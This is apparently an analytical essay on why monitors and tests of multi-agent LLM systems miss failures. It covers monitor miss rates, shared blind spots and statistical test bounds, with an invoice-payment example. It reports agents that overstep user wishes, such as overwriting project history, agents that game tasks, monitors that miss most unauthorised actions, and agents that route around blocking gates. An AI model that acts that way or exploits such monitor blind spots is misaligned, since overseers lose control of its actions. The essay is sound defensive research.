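Agents recover from many of their errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which agents exchange answers over several rounds. Of 500 debates that ended with the right answer, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. But a misunderstanding of the question persisted despite correction in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones. Part of this difference is true by definition, since a debate in which agents correct their errors usually ends with the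 right answer.

Agents in failed runs often had the information they needed to correct the error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error typically entered after 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, a message or an observation contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on this evidence. The sample contains no successful runs, so it doesn't show how often agents act on such evidence and save the task. But the results suggest that a monitor could catch some errors by comparing information the agents already have.

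### What recorded failures show

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known collection of multi-agent failures. Six experts read about 150 records of runs from five systems, without a list of failures to look for, and developed MAST, a classification with 14 types of failure in three categories. A language model then used it to classify failures in 1,642 records from seven systems that wrote software, solved mathematics problems or did general office and research tasks.

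| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Verification | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

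Three experts who applied the final definitions agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. But the experts labelled only five records per round and revised the definitions together between rounds. The language model reached a kappa of 0.77 against the experts and found 77% of the failures they marked, so the shares in the table are approximate.

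The 32% is too high an estimate of the share of failures that only a test with several agents could reveal, because even a single agent can act against its own reasoning. Without that type, the category shrinks to 19%. In one of the remaining failures, a phone agent knew the required format of a username but did not pass it on, its supervisor never asked, and the login failed repeatedly. Failures in the other two categories can also depend on the whole system. For example, a team of agents wrote a chess program that passed its review because it compiled, although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess.

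Cemri and colleagues found that the seven systems failed at 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. The systems used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have surpassed, so these rates are out of date. The types of failure may last longer, since adding a check of the result against the overall goal improved one system's success by up to 15.6% with the same model.

Pitre and colleagues offer newer figures, but for debates among open-weight models, not for agents that use many tools. Of their 7,300 tasks, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. They analysed the 3,211 of these that had gone through more than one round and found a failure to recover from an error in 94.9%. When most agents started with a wrong answer, the group kept a wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Larger teams made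 fewer reasoning errors but more often overruled a minority that was right. Access to documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

Classifications like MAST can also miss failures that start outside the agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, the model provider's content filter crashed the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Tests of the individual agents could not have revealed this, because the fault was in how the software handled the crash.

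### Failures that need more than one agent

In a report for Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid and colleagues describe six ways multi-agent systems fail. One is the cascade that began with the misread bar chart. In another, agents built on similar models make the same mistakes, which raises the separate question of whether one model can check another.

The remaining four come from how agents understand and influence each other. In one of the report's constructed examples, an agent that manages a power grid announces that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. A second agent, which writes public notices, takes this to mean power is back to normal and tells residents so. They switch everything on, and the substation fails again. Each agent uses the word correctly by the standards of its own field, so a test of either one alone would find nothing wrong.

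Agents can also conform to each other. For example, one agent in a panel planning a product launch might argue early for social media, and the others might agree instead of raising trade shows or business partners, both of which they might well have suggested if asked alone. Their agreement then looks like independent support for the plan, although they are only following the first agent.

A third problem is that agents fail to consider what other agents know or are about to do. For example, a sales agent predicts a 300% rise in demand for old game consoles. The purchasing agent orders a large stock, assuming prices will stay the same, while the pricing agent raises them by 250%. Either decision could make sense on its own, but together they leave the company with consoles that nobody wants at the new price.

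Finally, agents may have conflicting goals. If one agent has to keep products in stock and another has to limit the money spent on unsold goods, the first orders more and the second delays the orders. Each can do well on its own measure while the company loses money. Such conflicts are especially hard to test because they may develop only after the agents have reacted to each other many times.

Reid and colleagues do not estimate how often any of this happens, and their examples are illustrations, not incidents.

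### When one defect hides other failures

Running a test may still leave its case untested. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*. They monitored a system that searches a company's documents for debts missing from its accounts. Their test material covered 120 fictional companies, each with ten related documents, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. For 100 companies, they ran the system once on clean documents and once on documents with a single planted error, such as a wrong total, a wrong quantity or an impossible sequence of dates. The other 20 companies had only a clean run, for 220 runs in all.

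The system had two known defects in how its parts worked together. One stage treated every document as an invoice, even if it was a bank statement. Another was supposed to compare each document with related ones, but it never received those, so it approved everything. As a result, the system reported no errors in any run.

The monitors applied fixed rules and statistics to the system's records of its own processing. Some checked a single run, some compared runs, and one checked the system's structure by comparing the expected number of documents with the number processed.

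| What the monitors examined | Findings | Sent to people | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single run | 10,136 | 0 | Mostly data that did not fit the document, because the system read everything as an invoice |
| Differences across runs | 97 | 23 | Unusually incomplete data or unusual processing times in some runs |
| Structure | 220 | 220 | In every run, fewer documents processed than expected |

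The monitors found different problems, but none could tell runs with planted errors from clean ones. The stage that misread bank statements as invoices produced the same findings either way, about 46 per run. Boston and colleagues conclude that the defects hid the planted errors. This result was partly built into the experiment, since they knew in advance that the system detected nothing, and the monitors did not check the documents themselves. It is still a useful warning, because a team that counted 100 tests with planted errors might think it had tested the system's ability to find them, even though the system had never compared any documents.

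Automatic rules then sorted the 10,453 findings by severity, sending 243 to people and leaving 10,210 to automatic tracking. Boston and colleagues describe this as a 43-fold reduction in the work for human reviewers, but they also disclose that 220 of the 243 came from a fault in the test setup. Hidden files created by the Mac operating system had doubled the expected number of documents from ten to twenty, so documents seemed to be missing when the system had not lost any. Without those findings, 23 remain for people to examine.

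The sorting also depends on how the designers rated each monitor in advance. They had classed the findings about misread documents as marginal, so all 10,057 went to automatic tracking, where nobody would have had to review them. Yet these findings pointed to the most important problem in the system, a defect that made error detection impossible.

The study covers one system and one synthetic set of documents, and four of its five authors work for Reins AI, a company in this field. The study's advice to install monitoring early may be sound, but it also suits the company's business. Boston and colleagues limit the finding to defects that affect every document in the same way. A defect that appears only under certain conditions, such as a tool cutting off long documents, would hide errors only in those documents. At the payment company, tests with one-page invoices could work as intended while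 a wrong total on the last page of a long invoice went unnoticed.

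## Does a second monitor catch what the first one misses?

Designers often add a language-model monitor to fixed rules because it can assess cases that no rule describes. At the payment company, such a monitor could read each invoice together with the order and the supplier's earlier payments, and decide whether the proposed payment looks right. It might flag two €9,000 payments with the same invoice number, which none of the three rules checks for. But it will also miss some failures, and it adds less protection if the rules miss the same ones.

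### How often model-based monitors miss

In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses to question-answering, programming and reasoning tasks. Each pair had one acceptable response and one that broke a safety rule or exceeded its permissions, followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer, or gamed the task by meeting its wording but not its purpose. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates (correlation −0.54).

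Four of the models, when asked only for a yes or no, had these results:

| Monitor | Missed: safety and permissions | Missed: misleading hints | Missed: gaming the task | Missed: all | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 24% | 21% | 15% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% | 33% | 10% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% | 49% | 38% | 30% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 29% | 18% | 36% | 32% |

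DeepSeek-V3 missed almost no safety violations but missed a third of the answers that followed a misleading hint. GPT-4o-mini was weakest on safety violations, which the other three handled best. When the monitors had to quote evidence for their verdicts, Gemini's miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%.

Training a monitor on examples of one kind of misbehaviour helped it mainly to catch that kind. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on insecure program code. Its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, with false alarms on only 3% of acceptable programs. But its miss rate on programs that gamed their task rose from 49% to 86%, and was still 70% after training on all 153,581 examples. A team that trained its monitor on past failures and tested it only on similar ones would see a large improvement but would not detect the higher miss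 rate on other kinds of misbehaviour.

These rates are little guide to how a payment system would fare. Yang and colleagues mostly chose cheap models, which newer ones have surpassed, and deliberately provoked much of the misbehaviour. The uneven results across categories matter more here than the rates.

More recent figures come from a system in daily use, the "auto mode" of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In this mode, a language model decides whether many of the agent's actions may go ahead, so users approve fewer of them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the model missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. That is about nine actions, and the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the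 danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took a request to clean up some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

The gate's miss rate also depends heavily on the test. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the gate blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, a miss rate of 11%. An outside test used ambiguous requests and placed things the agent was allowed to change right next to things it was not. The gate missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) in that test, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary of the study. Some of those actions never reached the model, because auto mode automatically allows certain actions, such as editing files inside the project. The model still missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it was supposed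 to judge.

Even a monitor that recognises failures in a new setting may need a new alarm threshold. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applied a monitor to 1,882 runs of another project's agents. The monitor gave a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy run about 75% of the time. But at the threshold for a 5% alarm budget, it detected only 4.8% of the failed runs.

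### Why an average can hide a blind spot

Suppose testers collect 1,000 failures, of which 990 are routine and ten are of a rare kind. A monitor that catches 98% of the routine failures and none of the rare ones still catches 97% overall, so a reader who sees only the overall rate can't tell that it misses every rare failure.

This average is useful only if failures in operation have the same mix as those in the test. In the payment company example, corrected invoices made up 1% of payments but about half of all failures. If corrected invoices were the rare kind in this test, the same monitor would catch about 49% of the company's failures. Test sets should therefore match the mix of failures rather than the mix of tasks, but no one knows that mix until the failures are found.

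Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, can mislead even more. *AutoRAS* (2026) compared language models with human labels on 100 records of agents at work. The models checked each record for nine types of failure, so each model made 900 judgements. GPT-5.4 was right on 96.4% of them and the much older GPT-4o-mini on 94.9%. But if the human labels marked a failure as present in only 50 of the 900 cases, a monitor that always answered "no" would score 94.4%. We therefore can't tell from accuracy alone how many failures these models missed.

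### When failures are rare, most alarms are false

Suppose agents carry out a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor misses 20% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 80 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one in 126 of its alarms is real.

If a share *h* of actions is harmful, the miss rate is *m* and the false alarm rate is *f*, then the share of alarms that are real is

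*h*(1 − *m*) / [*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*].

A lower miss rate would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. A monitor that missed nothing would raise 100 real alarms instead of 80, alongside the same 9,999 false ones. At a miss rate of 20%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.008% for half of the alarms to be real. A larger share of the payment company's alarms would be real because its failures are more common. With about 20 failures in 10,000 payments, the same monitor would raise about 116 alarms a month, of which 16 would be real.

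Tests of monitors usually understate the share of alarms that are false. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from four combinations of a monitor and a collection of agent runs, and found that between 39% and 58% of the alarms were false. The share would probably be higher in ordinary use, because collections made for testing safety monitors usually contain far more unsafe runs.

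Yan and colleagues also found that a stricter threshold would not have fixed this. The monitors gave many false alarms the same risk scores as real ones, so any threshold that removed most false alarms would also have removed many real ones. People have to examine the alarms to tell them apart. Otherwise, software must either block all 10,079 actions, 9,999 of them harmless, or let some harmful ones through.

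### The limit set by what a monitor can see

Ray's theorem on enforceable rules assumed that every question about an action gets a correct answer, but Ray also analysed gates that rely on a fallible judge. For any given information, each miss rate has a lowest possible rate of false blocks. Ray calls this limit a frontier.

Suppose a gate is meant to stop duplicate payments, but it sees only suppliers, amounts and the past week's payments.

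| What the gate sees | Share of duplicates | Share of correct payments |
|---|---|---|
| Same supplier and amount as another payment that week | 60% | 1% |
| Same supplier, different amount | 30% | 19% |
| No other payment to that supplier that week | 10% | 80% |

If the gate blocks only payments in the first row, it misses 40% of duplicates and wrongly blocks 1% of correct payments. If it also blocks the second row, it misses 10% and wrongly blocks 20%. It misses no duplicates only if it blocks every payment. Blocking a random share of a row gives rates in between. For example, if the gate blocks the first row and a random half of the second, it misses 25% of duplicates and wrongly blocks 10.5% of correct payments.

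Better judgement can't improve on these combinations, because the gate can't distinguish between payments in the same row. By Ray's theorem, a group of monitors with the same information can't do better either. A second monitor can still help if the first uses that information poorly, but it can only move the system closer to the frontier. To move the frontier, the company needs new information, such as the invoice number, which would separate most duplicates from genuine repeat orders.

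Ray also describes a way to certify that a gate's miss rate is below a chosen limit. Testers run the gate on known violations and set its threshold so that it misses few enough of them. The guarantee holds for small samples and any distribution of the monitor's scores, but only if future violations resemble the known ones, as if all had come from the same source in random order. It covers only misses, so a gate that blocks everything would meet it.

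Ray tested 23 language models as monitors on 97 legitimate instructions and 35 unauthorised ones, using half of the instructions at a time to set the threshold. With a 5% limit on misses, the procedure made all 23 block everything. With a 10% limit, one of the better models, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the unauthorised instructions but blocked 78% of the legitimate ones.

The small number of examples is enough to explain the first result. In the standard version of this method, if the gate misses *k* of *n* known violations, the threshold is acceptable only when

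(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ the limit.

Half of 35 violations is 17 or 18, so even a monitor that missed none of them would have a value above 5%. A limit of 5% requires at least 19 known violations, and a limit of 1% requires at least 99. A company may not have that many examples of a rare kind of failure. It has no examples of a kind that nobody has foreseen, and the certificate does not cover failures of that kind.

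Certificates and frontiers for single decisions also leave out how agents react to a gate. Ray ran 389 tasks with and without one. A strict gate prevented 34 harmful outcomes, but 5 others occurred only with it in place. A more lenient gate prevented 29, and 22 others occurred only with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the new harmful outcomes may be random, since agents do not behave identically in every run. But an agent that cannot take one action will often try another, so the miss rate measured on recorded actions may not hold once the gate is in use.

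### Two monitors with the same blind spot

How much a second monitor helps depends first on how the system combines the two verdicts. If the system blocks an action when either monitor raises an alarm, a failure gets through only if both miss it. Requiring both to raise an alarm reduces false alarms but lets more failures through.

In Anthropic's gate, a quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and the same model then reasons more carefully about whatever that check flagged. The first check alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real overeager actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second check cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. This may still be a sensible trade for programmers who would otherwise turn the checks off.

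If either monitor can block an action on its own, adding a second one cannot increase misses on a given set of actions. Two monitors that each miss 20% of failures could together miss anywhere from none, if they never miss the same failure, to 20%, if they miss exactly the same ones. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But a second monitor can add false alarms. Two monitors that each flag 1% of good payments together flag between 1% and 2%.

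Independence is hard to justify when both monitors rely on the same agents. If the reader agent turns €1,450 into €14,500 and both monitors see only its output, both judge a wrong amount that looks normal. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause makes several components fail on the same task. A standard way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which treats a fraction *β* of each monitor's misses as shared and the rest as independent. If each monitor misses a share *m* of failures, the shared part is *c* = *βm*, and both miss

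*c* + (*m* − *c*)² / (1 − *c*).

If half of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, then *c* is 10% and the joint miss rate is about 11%, almost three times the 4% for independent monitors. A third monitor of the same kind would only reduce it to 10.1%, and adding more could never bring it below 10%.

Monitors can also miss the same failures without sharing a defect, because some cases are harder than others. In the earlier example, the company's rules missed 20% of failures on ordinary invoices and 90% on corrected ones. Suppose the company adds a second monitor with the same miss rates, and the rules and the new monitor err independently within each kind of invoice.

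| Kind of case | Failures a month | Uncaught with one monitor | Uncaught with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoice | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Corrected invoice | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| Total | 19.9 | 11.0 | 8.5 |

One monitor misses 55% of all failures, and two monitors together miss 43%, not the 30% that squaring the average would predict. The joint miss rate is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across failures, so when the miss rate varies across failures, adding a second monitor helps less than the average suggests.

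The second monitor also raises the share of uncaught failures that come from corrected invoices, from about four fifths to 95%. Adding similar monitors can therefore make a system safer overall while leaving a larger share of its remaining failures in the least-tested cases.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that using models from different companies may not be enough to avoid shared blind spots, because models with similar training data and methods tend to have similar weaknesses. It cites a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This agreement was strongest among the largest and most accurate models.

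On questions with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time, so 60% is well above chance. But that figure measures how often the models' wrong answers match. It does not give *β*, the shared fraction of misses, which for monitors that answer only yes or no depends on how often both are wrong on the same case.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how shared errors affect a majority vote. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but it was often outvoted.

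Panels of language models that judge other models' work have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine such judges were worth only about 2.0 to 2.4 independent ones, and that the best single judge did better than the panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that adding judges cannot overcome this if their errors are positively correlated. If the errors of any two judges have the same correlation *ρ*, then by the usual formula *n* judges are worth

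*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones, which never exceeds 1/*ρ*. Nine judges are worth two at a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.3.

### What voting achieved in one pipeline

Comparing voting with the best single model can be unfair to voting, because it assumes the company already knows which model is best. Tunctürk and colleagues tested voting in their pipeline for chemical hazard statements, though with agents doing the work, not monitors. Three models read the same saved web pages, and the system kept every hazard statement that a majority reported. Of the 270 calls on the nine substances, 267 were valid.

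The estimates below assume that 80% of requests concern substances with two or more hazard statements.

| System | Failed runs | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Majority vote, as observed | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% |

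Voting clearly protected against the weakest model. Of the 37 failures by a single model, 36 did not affect the result. But voting did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini, which never failed. Voting would be safer than picking a model at random if the company had no idea which was best. If it already had good evidence for GPT-5-mini, the other two models could outvote the right answer.

The software that combines the answers can also fail. If it fails with probability *v*, and the models jointly fail with probability *Φ*, the whole system fails with probability

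*v* + (1 − *v*)*Φ*.

Adding models can reduce *Φ* but not *v*. The calculated estimate in the table assumes that *v* is 0.1%. If *v* is 5%, the estimate rises to between 8.3% and 10.8%, which largely erases the advantage over Gemini. Adding monitors has the same limit, because the software that collects their alarms and blocks the action is also a single point of failure.

The only failed vote happened after a server error removed Gemini's answer, which meant the two remaining models had to agree. Qwen left out one hazard statement, so the system lost it. Tunctürk and colleagues had not included this two-model fallback in their calculation.

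The sample is too small to show how often the models fail together. Repeated runs on one substance tended to have the same outcome, and all seven of Gemini's failures concerned a single substance. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore put the effective sample between 9 and 267. If failures were independent, Gemini and Qwen should both have failed on about three runs, but they never failed on the same one. However, of the seven substances with several statements, Gemini failed on one and Qwen on three, so there was a 4 in 7 chance of no overlap even if their failures were unrelated. When each substance was counted only once, there was no longer a clear difference between the vote and the best model.

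### What a different kind of monitor can add

The case for diverse monitors is strongest when they use different evidence, not just different models. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that proposes a standard command to delete old build files and compile the program again. A settings file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one project, it removes only files that the computer can recreate, but in another, it deletes the program's source code. Any monitor that reads only the command must give the same verdict in both cases.

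The Caper system first runs each command in an isolated copy of the environment and records what happens. A language model then receives a short report of the effects, such as changed files and attempts to connect to the internet, and compares them with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and sends the agent an explanation.

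Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six other systems, including Anthropic's auto mode with the same language model as judge. On 682 programming tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with the others. On 102 tasks in which a tool deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone, harm occurred in 7.8% with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of the others. Each of these tasks had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, and Caper blocked only 1% of the twins. Monitors that read only text blocked dangerous commands and their twins alike. Asking a model to predict a command's effects reduced harm but not false blocks, while observing the effects reduced both. This fits Ray's frontier, since Caper gave its judge information that the others lacked.

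The researchers built the second set of tasks themselves to test the weakness that Caper addresses, and they ran each task only once, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere. Caper cannot undo effects outside its isolated environment, so it cuts off the network during the trial run. The payment company therefore could not use it to try out a real bank transfer.

The company could still choose monitors that fail for different reasons. A rule that rejects repeated invoice numbers doesn't depend on how a language model interprets a document, while a language model might correctly read "18.000" on a German invoice as eighteen thousand. A third check could compare the company's payments with the suppliers' own account statements. That check would come too late to stop a payment, but it wouldn't rely on the reader agent's output. The Gradient Institute also recommends combining rules, human review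 and models with different training.

Different models can also catch different failures, as the uneven results in *AutoMonitor-Bench* suggest. However, *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found that monitors became more alike as they improved, which left less to gain from combining them. The company would therefore have to measure the gain with the monitors it uses, separately for each kind of case. For corrected invoices, that means collecting known failures and counting how many both monitors miss.

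## How much does failure-free testing prove about rare cases?

A run of tests without failures puts an upper limit on how often a system fails, and a longer run lowers that limit. Suppose the payment company's agents process 3,000 invoices and an auditor finds every payment correct. The agents may never fail on such invoices, or they may fail on one in 5,000. A system with that failure probability would still process 3,000 invoices without a failure about 55% of the time.

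### The bound after a clean run

If tasks fail independently, each with probability *θ*, then *n* tasks all succeed with probability (1 − *θ*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *θ* at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *θ*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *θ* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

From about 30 tests on, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Tests without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability | Failures per 10,000 payments at that bound |
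|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The 95% means that testers who use this method will set the bound too low at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this system's failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. Concluding that would require an assumption about how reliable the system probably was before anyone tested it.

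If one of the 3,000 payments had been wrong, the bound would be 0.16% instead of 0.10%. To get back to 0.10%, the company would need about 4,700 tests in total, with no other failures.

The same formula works for harm that the monitor doesn't catch, if the testers run the agents and the monitor together and count only the wrong payments that go out.

### Targets that testing cannot reach

Ruling out a failure probability one-tenth as large takes ten times as many tests, so testing soon becomes impractical for very safe systems. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the formula to self-driving cars. American traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per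 hour, would need about 12.5 years.

This is the best case, since even good cars will probably cause some deaths over such distances. If the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, it would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles to estimate their death rate to within 20%, and the same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far. More common harms take fewer miles to test for. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the cars don't injure people more often.

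RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that the safety of driverless cars may be impossible to measure accurately until large numbers of them are on the road. The evidence meant to justify public use would then come from that use.

Aircraft software has even stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met this target would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for a failure. A failure-free test would have to run about three times as long to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the target.

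Repairing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem. Each repair creates a new program, so engineers have tried to predict its failure probability from the trend over earlier repairs. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend for an experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs after one repair and 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

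Using redundant components doesn't remove the need for this testing either. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can confirm that the components fail independently at such low failure rates.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites Littlewood and Strigini (1993) on the same limit for software that needs ultra-high dependability. It adds that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but notes that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. A system could still meet the target even if no one could prove it in an acceptable time.

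The payment company is in a better position because it can accept a higher failure probability and run tests faster than it makes real payments. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing for the one-in-a-billion target, but a system with one input a month needs only 16 days if each test takes a tenth of a second. However, they note that someone has to check whether each result is right, which often takes longer than running the test. If the auditor needs five minutes per payment, checking 3,000 tests takes 250 hours and checking 30,000 takes 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

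### Ordinary invoices and one odd kind

A bound also applies only to the kinds of task that the tests included. In a simplified example without the corrected invoices, 99.9% of the company's payments are routine. The other 0.1%, or ten payments a month, are for mixed documents, which bill for one delivery and credit another. All 3,000 test invoices were routine, so the bound does not apply to payments for mixed documents.

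Replacing each failure probability in the weighted sum over kinds of case with its upper bound *u* gives a bound for the whole system:

*θ* ≤ *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + …

For a kind that nobody has tested, the only safe value of *u* is 1. A value that high is plausible because a single fault can affect every document of one kind. For example, if the reader agent always ignores credits, it gets every mixed document wrong.

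After the 3,000 routine tests, routine payments contribute 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001, to the sum. Mixed documents contribute 0.001 × 1, also 0.001. The total is about 0.002, so the tests cannot rule out a rate of 20 failures in 10,000 payments.

Testing another 3,000 routine invoices without a failure would halve their contribution but leave that of the mixed documents unchanged, lowering the total to about 15. Testing just 30 mixed documents without a failure instead would lower the total more, to about 11, because the bound on their failure rate would fall from 100% to 9.5%.

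The figure of 11 combines two 95% bounds. Each is wrong at most 5% of the time, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. For 95% confidence in the total, the company can use a 97.5% bound for each kind of invoice, which replaces the 3 in 3/*n* with about 3.7. The total is then about 13, still below the 15 from testing only routine invoices.

The difference grows when a failure on a mixed document costs more than a routine failure, for example €10,000 instead of €100.

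| Tests without failure | Failures not excluded in 10,000 payments | Loss not excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 routine | 20 | €101,000 |
| 6,000 routine | 15 | €100,500 |
| 3,000 routine and 30 mixed | 11 | €10,500 |

The second batch of routine tests lowers the possible loss by less than 1%, while the 30 mixed documents lower it by about 90%.

The company could reduce the possible loss further with the same number of tests. If every test costs the same, the possible loss is lowest when the number of tests for each kind is proportional to the square root of the product of its share of payments and the cost of a failure. About 730 of the 3,030 tests should then use mixed documents, although these make up only one payment in a thousand. If none of the tests failed, the loss that the company couldn't exclude would be about €1,700. If a failure cost the same for every kind, the rule would assign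 only about 90 tests to mixed documents.

### Three readings of the claim

A system can be more reliable overall than it is on its least-tested kind of case. Even if the agents got every mixed document wrong, the 3,000 routine tests would still support the conclusion that the company pays at least 99.8% of its invoices correctly. The claim that a system is only as trustworthy as its least-tested edge case is therefore false if taken literally.

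The claim is partly right as a limit on what the evidence supports. Even a million routine tests without a failure would not bring the upper bound below about ten failures in 10,000 payments, because all the untested mixed documents could still fail. How much this matters depends on how common mixed documents are and how much their failures cost. If they made up only 0.001% of payments, they could cause at most about one failure every ten months. At the company's actual share, and at €10,000 per mixed-document failure, they account for 99% of the loss that 3,000 routine tests can't rule out.

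The claim can also refer to cases that nobody has listed, which the sum leaves out. Because the shares of the listed kinds add up to 1, the result looks complete even if an important kind is missing.

Drawing the tests at random from real payments partly solves this, because unlisted kinds then appear as often as they do in use. If a random sample of 3,000 has no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for the whole mix is 0.1%, even if some kinds are unlisted. But this can't rule out a kind that makes up 0.1% of payments and always fails, since a sample of this size has a 5% chance of containing none. The sample also gives only a weak bound for any one rare kind. If it contains three mixed documents, which is the average for a sample of this size, their failure probability could still be about 63%.

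### When 3,000 tests count as fewer

The formula treats every test as independent. If the company runs 300 invoices ten times each, it has 3,000 results, but if the outcome depends mainly on the invoice, the bound on the failure rate is closer to 1% than to 0.1%. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each of the nine substances in their voting experiment only once, the upper end of their estimate for GPT-5-mini's failure probability rose from 3.6% to 33.5%.

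Running 3,000 different invoices once each therefore gives better evidence of the overall failure probability than running the same invoices repeatedly. Repeated runs test whether an agent that has handled a particular invoice correctly will do so again.

Rabanser and colleagues tested this by running 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks, such as web research, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. A model's consistency score on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is its success rate. Averaged over the tasks, the scores range from 0.55 to 0.87 on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

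These scores make the agents look more reliable than they are. With five runs, a task scores 0.36 if one run's outcome differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. A score of 0.87 therefore means that the outcome changed between runs on about 14% to 20% of the tasks, and a score of 0.55 means that it changed on about 47% to 70%. An agent can also score high by failing consistently. The least accurate agent succeeded on only 16.7% of tasks but had a consistency score of 0.80.

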